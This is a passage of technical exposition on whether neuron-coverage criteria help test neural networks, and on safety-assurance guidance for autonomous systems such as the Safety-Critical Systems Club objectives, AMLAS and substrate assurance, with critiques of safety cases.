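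The analogy with MC/DC is loose. MC/DC isolates the effect of one condition by holding the others fixed, but holding the signs of the other neurons fixed still lets their values change. In an example from the paper, a small network has three neurons in one layer and three in the next. For one input, the totals in the earlier layer are 0.4, 0 and −0.1, and for another they are −1, 2 and −1. Only the first neuron changes sign, since the definition counts zero as positive. The first neuron in the next layer goes from 0.8 to −14, so the two inputs cover the pair formed by these two neurons. But the drop to −14 comes entirely from the second neuron in the earlier layer, which rose from 0 to 2 and has a weight of −7. If only the first neuron had changed, the later total would have fallen to 0 and kept its sign.

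Sun and colleagues tested the criteria on ten small networks that recognise handwritten digits with at least 97% accuracy. Their program generated pairs of inputs to cover as many neuron pairs as possible, and reached 86.7% to 100% sign-sign coverage. Across the four criteria, 2.4% to 21.1% of the input pairs were adversarial examples, nearly identical inputs that the network classified differently.

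So the method finds errors, but the experiment doesn't show that coverage is the reason. The program also looked for the smallest change that would cover each neuron pair, and small changes can produce adversarial examples. Li and Ma (2019) raised a similar doubt in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, presented in the same conference session as DeepConcolic, the testing tool from Ashmore and his co-authors. Their preliminary study on two data sets suggested that searching for adversarial examples may contribute more to finding errors than coverage does.

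### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

By 2021, Ashmore and Banks had identified four conditions that make coverage informative for ordinary software, and concluded that none of them holds for neural networks. Three of the conditions are that the requirements are complete, that they are broken down into small units, and that each unit's behaviour is closely linked to the structure of its code. The fourth is that engineers can measure coverage efficiently, but highly optimised hardware may not give them access to individual neurons.

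The last condition is the least serious. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (2020), Chen, Yan and colleagues needed about four minutes on average to measure simple neuron coverage for 1,000 inputs on a workstation, although sign-sign coverage was too slow for their main study. The link between structure and behaviour matters much more. Ashmore and Banks describe it as indirect and poorly understood in neural networks, and later experiments support them.

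Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether suites with higher neuron coverage exposed more errors. They modified two standard methods of generating adversarial examples so that the examples also activated more neurons, and produced 2,095 test suites for eight networks. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and errors exposed, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with negative correlations in 44 of 64 results.

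Earlier studies had added adversarial inputs to a test set and seen coverage rise, but any extra inputs might have that effect. Chen and colleagues tested this with 5,000 ordinary images that gave a network 58.5% coverage on one measure. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage to 63.8%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

They then kept the test sets the same size and varied the share of adversarial inputs, using nine combinations of network and data set. For the same measure, only 1 of 29 comparisons showed at least a moderate positive correlation between coverage and that share, and 13 were negative. In a smaller trial of the sign-sign criterion, on one image classifier and 200 test sets, the correlation was −0.54, meaning that test sets with more adversarial inputs tended to have lower coverage.

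Language models give a similar result. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) made small changes to text that a model had classified correctly. Some changes were harmless and others caused errors. The changes that caused errors increased coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than the harmless ones. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Ren and colleagues left out sign-sign coverage, the criterion closest to MC/DC, because it takes a lot of computation, so it has had little testing on language models.

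Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) raise a reasonable objection to judging coverage this way. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, they argue that coverage is different from the ability to find faults. A suite of only edge cases may find many faults while leaving ordinary inputs untested. Even for ordinary software, a study of Java programs cited by Chen and colleagues found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and fault-finding once the size of the test suite was fixed.

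But coverage also helps engineers investigate what the tests of ordinary software missed. When no test has run a branch of the "on ground" function, an engineer can read the branch and work out why. This is harder with a network because an uncovered pair of neurons has no requirement attached to it, and usually no meaning that anyone can read. That seems a stronger reason than the weak correlations to doubt that coverage can be as useful for networks as it is for ordinary software.

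Researchers have continued to propose new coverage measures. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists examples from 2017 to 2024. Kim and colleagues examine one from 2023 that measures how widely neurons' outputs vary. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that give 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, so coverage falls even though the team has done more testing. The inventors chose to ignore tests that lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Test coverage for networks, another of the lifecycle survey's open challenges (MV02), remains unsolved.

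Ashmore and Banks still think developers could use these measures to decide whether more training data are worth collecting, compare training data with verification data, generate extra inputs, choose between networks that perform equally well, and monitor a network in use.

The evidence for using coverage is best when the goal is to compare data sets. Ren and colleagues found that coverage rose as expected with more varied inputs in 26 of 33 configurations, and with a more even mix of classes in 30 of 33. The evidence is weaker for using coverage to guide input generation, which increased the number of adversarial examples by less than 5%.

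Choosing one network over another because it has higher test coverage looks risky. Among Sun and colleagues' ten networks, the one with the lowest sign-sign coverage (86.7%) also had the smallest share of adversarial examples under that criterion (5.8%). A network with 99.7% coverage had the largest share (18.9%).

A promising alternative for monitoring is to measure how far a network's internal activity on a new input differs from its activity on the training data. Chen and colleagues found that test-set coverage based on one such "surprise" measure had at least a moderate correlation with the share of adversarial inputs in five of their nine combinations. But the coverage measure was sensitive to its settings. When they excluded the most surprising tenth of values, one correlation went from 0.71 to −0.86. On more complex image sets, adversarial inputs were often no more surprising than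 ordinary ones, so a monitor based on surprise could miss them.

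## From evidence to a safety case in defence and other critical uses

A team that has checked its training data and tested its model still has to explain why the results show that a particular vehicle or weapon is acceptably safe. Ashmore helped write guidance on this for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, whose Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group includes engineers from universities, industry and government. Alexander, Ashmore and Banks (2017) wrote an early paper for the group, *The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety*. Alexander, Ashmore and colleagues (2019) published the first version of the guidance, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*. Ashmore is also a named author of the second version, by Alexander, Asgari and colleagues (2020).

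The Safety-Critical Systems Club published the third version in 2022 under the working group's name. It lists Ashmore among 33 contributors, with a warning that they do not necessarily agree with all of it. His influence is clearest in the section on system architecture, which the group based heavily on the lifecycle survey he wrote with Calinescu and Paterson. The catalogue entry for *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) credits only the working group, so it does not show whether he contributed. There appears to be no later version, and the club's undated page for its *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group* still presents the third version as the published guidance.

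### Three levels of objectives

An assurance objective is something a developer should show to be true of an autonomous system. The 2022 version has 44 objectives at three levels.

| Level | Purpose | In a self-driving car | In medical diagnosis | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Prevent faults in the model and in the software and hardware that run it | Planning a route | Classifying an image as benign or malignant | 19 |
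| Autonomy architecture | Tolerate the faults that remain | Checking the sensors' health and whether the route makes sense | Checking the image for damage, or using several classifiers | 11 |
| Platform | Define what the whole may and may not do | The car | The scanner, patient records, network and diagnostic model together | 14 |

The architecture level has the same purpose as the survey's "tolerated" desideratum, which is for the system to cope when the model is wrong. The platform level also covers the people around the system. Under objective PLT1-4, developers consider foreseeable misuse, but the group warns them not to assume that an operator who opposes the machine is misusing it. The group cites a real accident, similar to Ashmore's thrust-reverser example, in which conventional software kept the reversers locked although the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft ran off the runway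 and people died.

### One hazard at all three levels

Suppose a self-driving car enters thick fog, and its camera's training images include none.

Objective COM1-4, at the computation level, is to protect the model against distribution shift, mainly by detecting the shift and choosing a balance between false alarms and missed shifts. The group warns against comparing the training data with the inputs in use too rigidly. Developers may have deliberately added images of rare events, so ordinary driving can differ from the training set without any danger. Data can also look the same statistically when their meaning has changed. For example, if a feature's values are symmetric around zero and all change sign, their distribution stays the same.

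An appendix illustrates how the work might vary with the risk. At the basic level, developers can detect a shift across many inputs, and at the highest they can also detect a single unusual input and have tested the detector. The difference matters for a car in fog at 70 mph. The car covers about 31 metres a second, so a detector that needed five seconds of images would raise the alarm after about 156 metres, whereas the UK Highway Code gives a typical stopping distance of 96 metres at that speed.

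An alarm needs a response, and Objective ARC1-2, at the architecture level, covers how to handle an input that the training data do not support. As with a rejected output, the car might fall back on its last good value or a fixed safe one. It might also use a value from another sensor or discard the model's output. Keeping the last known positions of pedestrians would be risky, so the car may need another sensor, such as radar. The group also suggests replacing the input with the closest one that the training data do support. That looks dangerous in fog, because the closest clear image might show an empty road.

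ARC1-2 is mainly meant for a car that has left its intended operational domain. If the company always meant the car to drive in fog, the missing fog images are a flaw in the training data, which falls under the computation-level objectives for data. The group accepts that the two cases can be hard to tell apart.

Deciding what the car should do next is a platform question. Under PLT1-2, developers define acceptably safe behaviour, which may include a safe state where the car can remain for a long time. Stopping is not enough by itself, because the car might be in a motorway lane or on a level crossing. In fog, it may be safer to drive slowly to the next exit.

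PLT1-6 adds longer-term monitoring. If the company's cars routinely encounter fog they were not designed for, the company needs to change something, such as the requirements, the assumptions behind its tests or the training of operators. A fleet might drive millions of miles a day, so the company also needs a reasoned way to choose which data to examine. It might favour data from cars that have been in unusual conditions.

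These decisions depend on one another. The route to a safe state determines how much time the car has, and therefore how quickly the detector must work. A team that tuned the detector before anyone had defined the safe state would have to guess the required speed.

### Why developers choose their own methods

The working group wrote for many industries with different development processes and regulators, so it states the outcomes it wants and gives examples of how to achieve them, without requiring a particular method or structure of argument. It deliberately uses words such as "appropriate" and "suitable", and expects developers to explain and justify how they interpret them. Objectives written this way can stay the same when techniques change, so a better fog detector would not require a new version of COM1-4.

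The drawback is that a developer can set an easy standard. COM2-5 calls for an appropriate level of test coverage, but nobody knows what level is enough for a neural network. A company could measure the coverage it has already achieved and then argue that this level was appropriate. The illustrative appendix doesn't solve the problem. At its highest level, tests should suitably cover internal features such as neuron activations, although later experiments found little connection between that kind of coverage and the errors that tests expose. The group says it has less confidence in this appendix than in the objectives.

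Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), which the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme released in February 2021, gives developers more direction. Calinescu and Paterson helped write it, but Ashmore did not. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage has a standard argument pattern that developers use to connect their evidence to a safety claim and to state their assumptions and uncertainties. In the fog example, they might use a safety requirement to set the number of images needed at each range of visibility. They would then collect the images, check them against those numbers and argue that they are sufficient.

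The working group compared its guidance with AMLAS and concluded that the guidance suitably covered the same topics. It set aside 6 of AMLAS's 18 objectives because they concern the structure of the argument, which the group leaves open. The comparison was high-level, and the group was assessing its own work. AMLAS focuses on supervised learning that finishes before deployment, while the club's guidance also covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and the whole platform. A team could sensibly use AMLAS to build its argument about the model and the club's objectives to look for omissions. The University of York recommends something similar in SACE, its guidance for autonomous systems in complex environments, which refers readers to the club's objectives as a complementary source.

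### Whether the objectives work in practice

In the second version of its objectives, the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2020) acknowledged that nobody had yet used them across an entire autonomous system. By 2022 people had applied them to several projects, which led to small changes such as removing a redundant platform objective. But the club still did not consider the objectives "proven through use", and said that their justification was much stronger in theory than in practice. It also admitted that it was often unclear how best to satisfy an objective, or how to demonstrate that a developer had done so.

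In February 2024 the group moved its comparisons with other guidance into a separate document, the Safety-Critical Systems Club's supporting material for *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2024). It explained that confidence in the content of the 2022 version "has been established". This is more confident than the 2022 statement, but it doesn't cover the guidance's results. Comparisons can show that the list includes what other experts consider important, but showing that the objectives make systems safer would require records of the faults that teams found or missed when using them on real projects.

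### The program and the chip it runs on

Only 2 of the 19 computation objectives are about hardware, and the group lists the integration of software with hardware as a known gap. Ashmore and Sharp had already addressed part of this problem in a 2020 conference paper, "Assurance Argument Elements for Off-the-shelf, Complex Computational Hardware". They drew on it for *Generic Assurance Topics for Any Type of Programmable Content*, which separates the program from the substrate. The program includes software and data, and produces the behaviour a user sees. The substrate is the physical medium, usually a processor, that the program runs on.

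A program can depart from its requirements in the three ways described earlier: the developer misunderstands them, expected behaviour is missing, or unexpected behaviour is present. Ashmore and Sharp apply this to a neural network that recognises objects in a vehicle's camera images. Relevant training data help to prevent misunderstanding. Performance measures that count some mistakes as worse than others help to reveal missing behaviour. For example, mistaking a pedestrian for a road marking is worse than reading a 50 mph sign as 30. Tests with images from a faulty camera help to reveal unexpected behaviour.

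Ashmore and Sharp think that nobody can write a complete set of requirements for the substrate. One chip supports many programs, each of which uses only a fraction of what the chip can do, and its behaviour depends on everything from its instruction set down to the physics of its transistors. They therefore ask how a programmer's expectations of the chip could be wrong. Sometimes the chip can behave as expected but isn't doing so, which engineers can usually control through its configuration. In other cases, no configuration could make it behave as expected. They derive eight topics from this. Their example is an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, which combines a graphics processor, an ordinary processor and two accelerators for neural networks.

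| Substrate topic | Concern or precaution for the object recogniser |
|---|---|
| Initialisation | Document and justify the chip's settings, including debugging features |
| Interference | Monitor the settings during use, and consider other software on the chip |
| Environment | Protect against the combined effect of many vehicles' active sensors in a crowded street |
| Integration | Add a simpler object detector on separate hardware, and consider how independent it is |
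| Malicious activity | Assume that a hidden hardware Trojan is very hard to rule out |
| Experience | The program may run on a part of the chip that the developer did not expect |
| Documentation | The manual may contain errors or omit features |
| Development | The model may run on an accelerator after training on a graphics processor, so repeat the tests on the final hardware |

The first five topics concern behaviour that the chip could deliver, and the last three concern mistaken beliefs about what it can do.

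A safety argument has to cover the program and the substrate together because some failures come from the combination. Suppose a developer tests the object recogniser on the graphics processor, but under a heavy workload the car runs it on an accelerator that rounds numbers differently. The network gives a distant shape a score of 0.503 for "pedestrian" and 0.497 for "shadow". If the accelerator rounds both to 0.50, the car may choose the wrong label. An accurate test report for the graphics processor would not reveal this problem, and neither would evidence that the accelerator works as its manufacturer intended.

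Ashmore and Sharp also apply the topics to quantum computers and to computation by chemical reactions, where hazards include uncleaned vessels. They intend the list as an agenda for developers and regulators when a technology has no standard of its own. Like the working group, they reason that standards should keep up with the technology but not change too often. The same eight topics apply to the newer chips NVIDIA has since released.

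The list's weakness is that it depends on both the developer and the regulator understanding the technology in detail, which Ashmore and Sharp concede is not easy. They also say the topics need several fully worked examples before becoming a formal recommendation.

### Defence practice and frontier AI

Dstl's 2021 guide, one of its short "biscuit books", introduces AI assurance to newcomers. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), is a UK Ministry of Defence directive on how teams should put the ministry's ethical principles for AI into practice. Both were published under their organisation's name, and nothing connects Ashmore with either. A directive can make someone responsible for obtaining evidence, but engineers still have to decide what evidence a particular drone or targeting aid needs. Guidance such as AMLAS and the club's objectives can help them decide.

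Safety cases have also reached the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI describes introducing them in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The idea of tolerating faults applies well to these models. For example, a developer could keep a model off the internet during training or build a way to halt it from outside, and neither measure would rely on the model behaving correctly. Objectives such as COM1-4 and ARC1-2 are harder to apply because, like the lifecycle survey, they assume a bounded operational domain.

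### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

The main criticism of safety cases is that people can build them to confirm what they already believe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She wants them to look for ways it could be unsafe instead.

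In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards. Those involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and preparing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. He recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and clearer, and proposed calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong.

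Another reply is to make the search for weaknesses part of the argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes templates for "defeaters", which are reasons an argument might fail. For the claim that a car detects fog in time, one defeater would be that the team tested the detector only on simulated fog. The team then has to answer that objection or weaken its claim. This helps, but a team convinced that its car is safe may write only the defeaters it can answer, so it matters that someone independent adds more.

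A list of objectives from outside the company also makes it harder to leave out an awkward subject. Under the working group's 2020 guidance, developers could argue that they need not consider an objective at all, but the 2022 version mentions only arguments for treating one superficially.

The criticism applies especially to machine learning because developers can change the operational domain after seeing the test results. If a car's classifier fails in fog, the company can retrain it on foggy images or declare that the car is not meant for fog. Either choice can produce a tidy safety case, but the second is honest only if the car stays out of fog, which the company can check with the monitoring described in PLT1-6.
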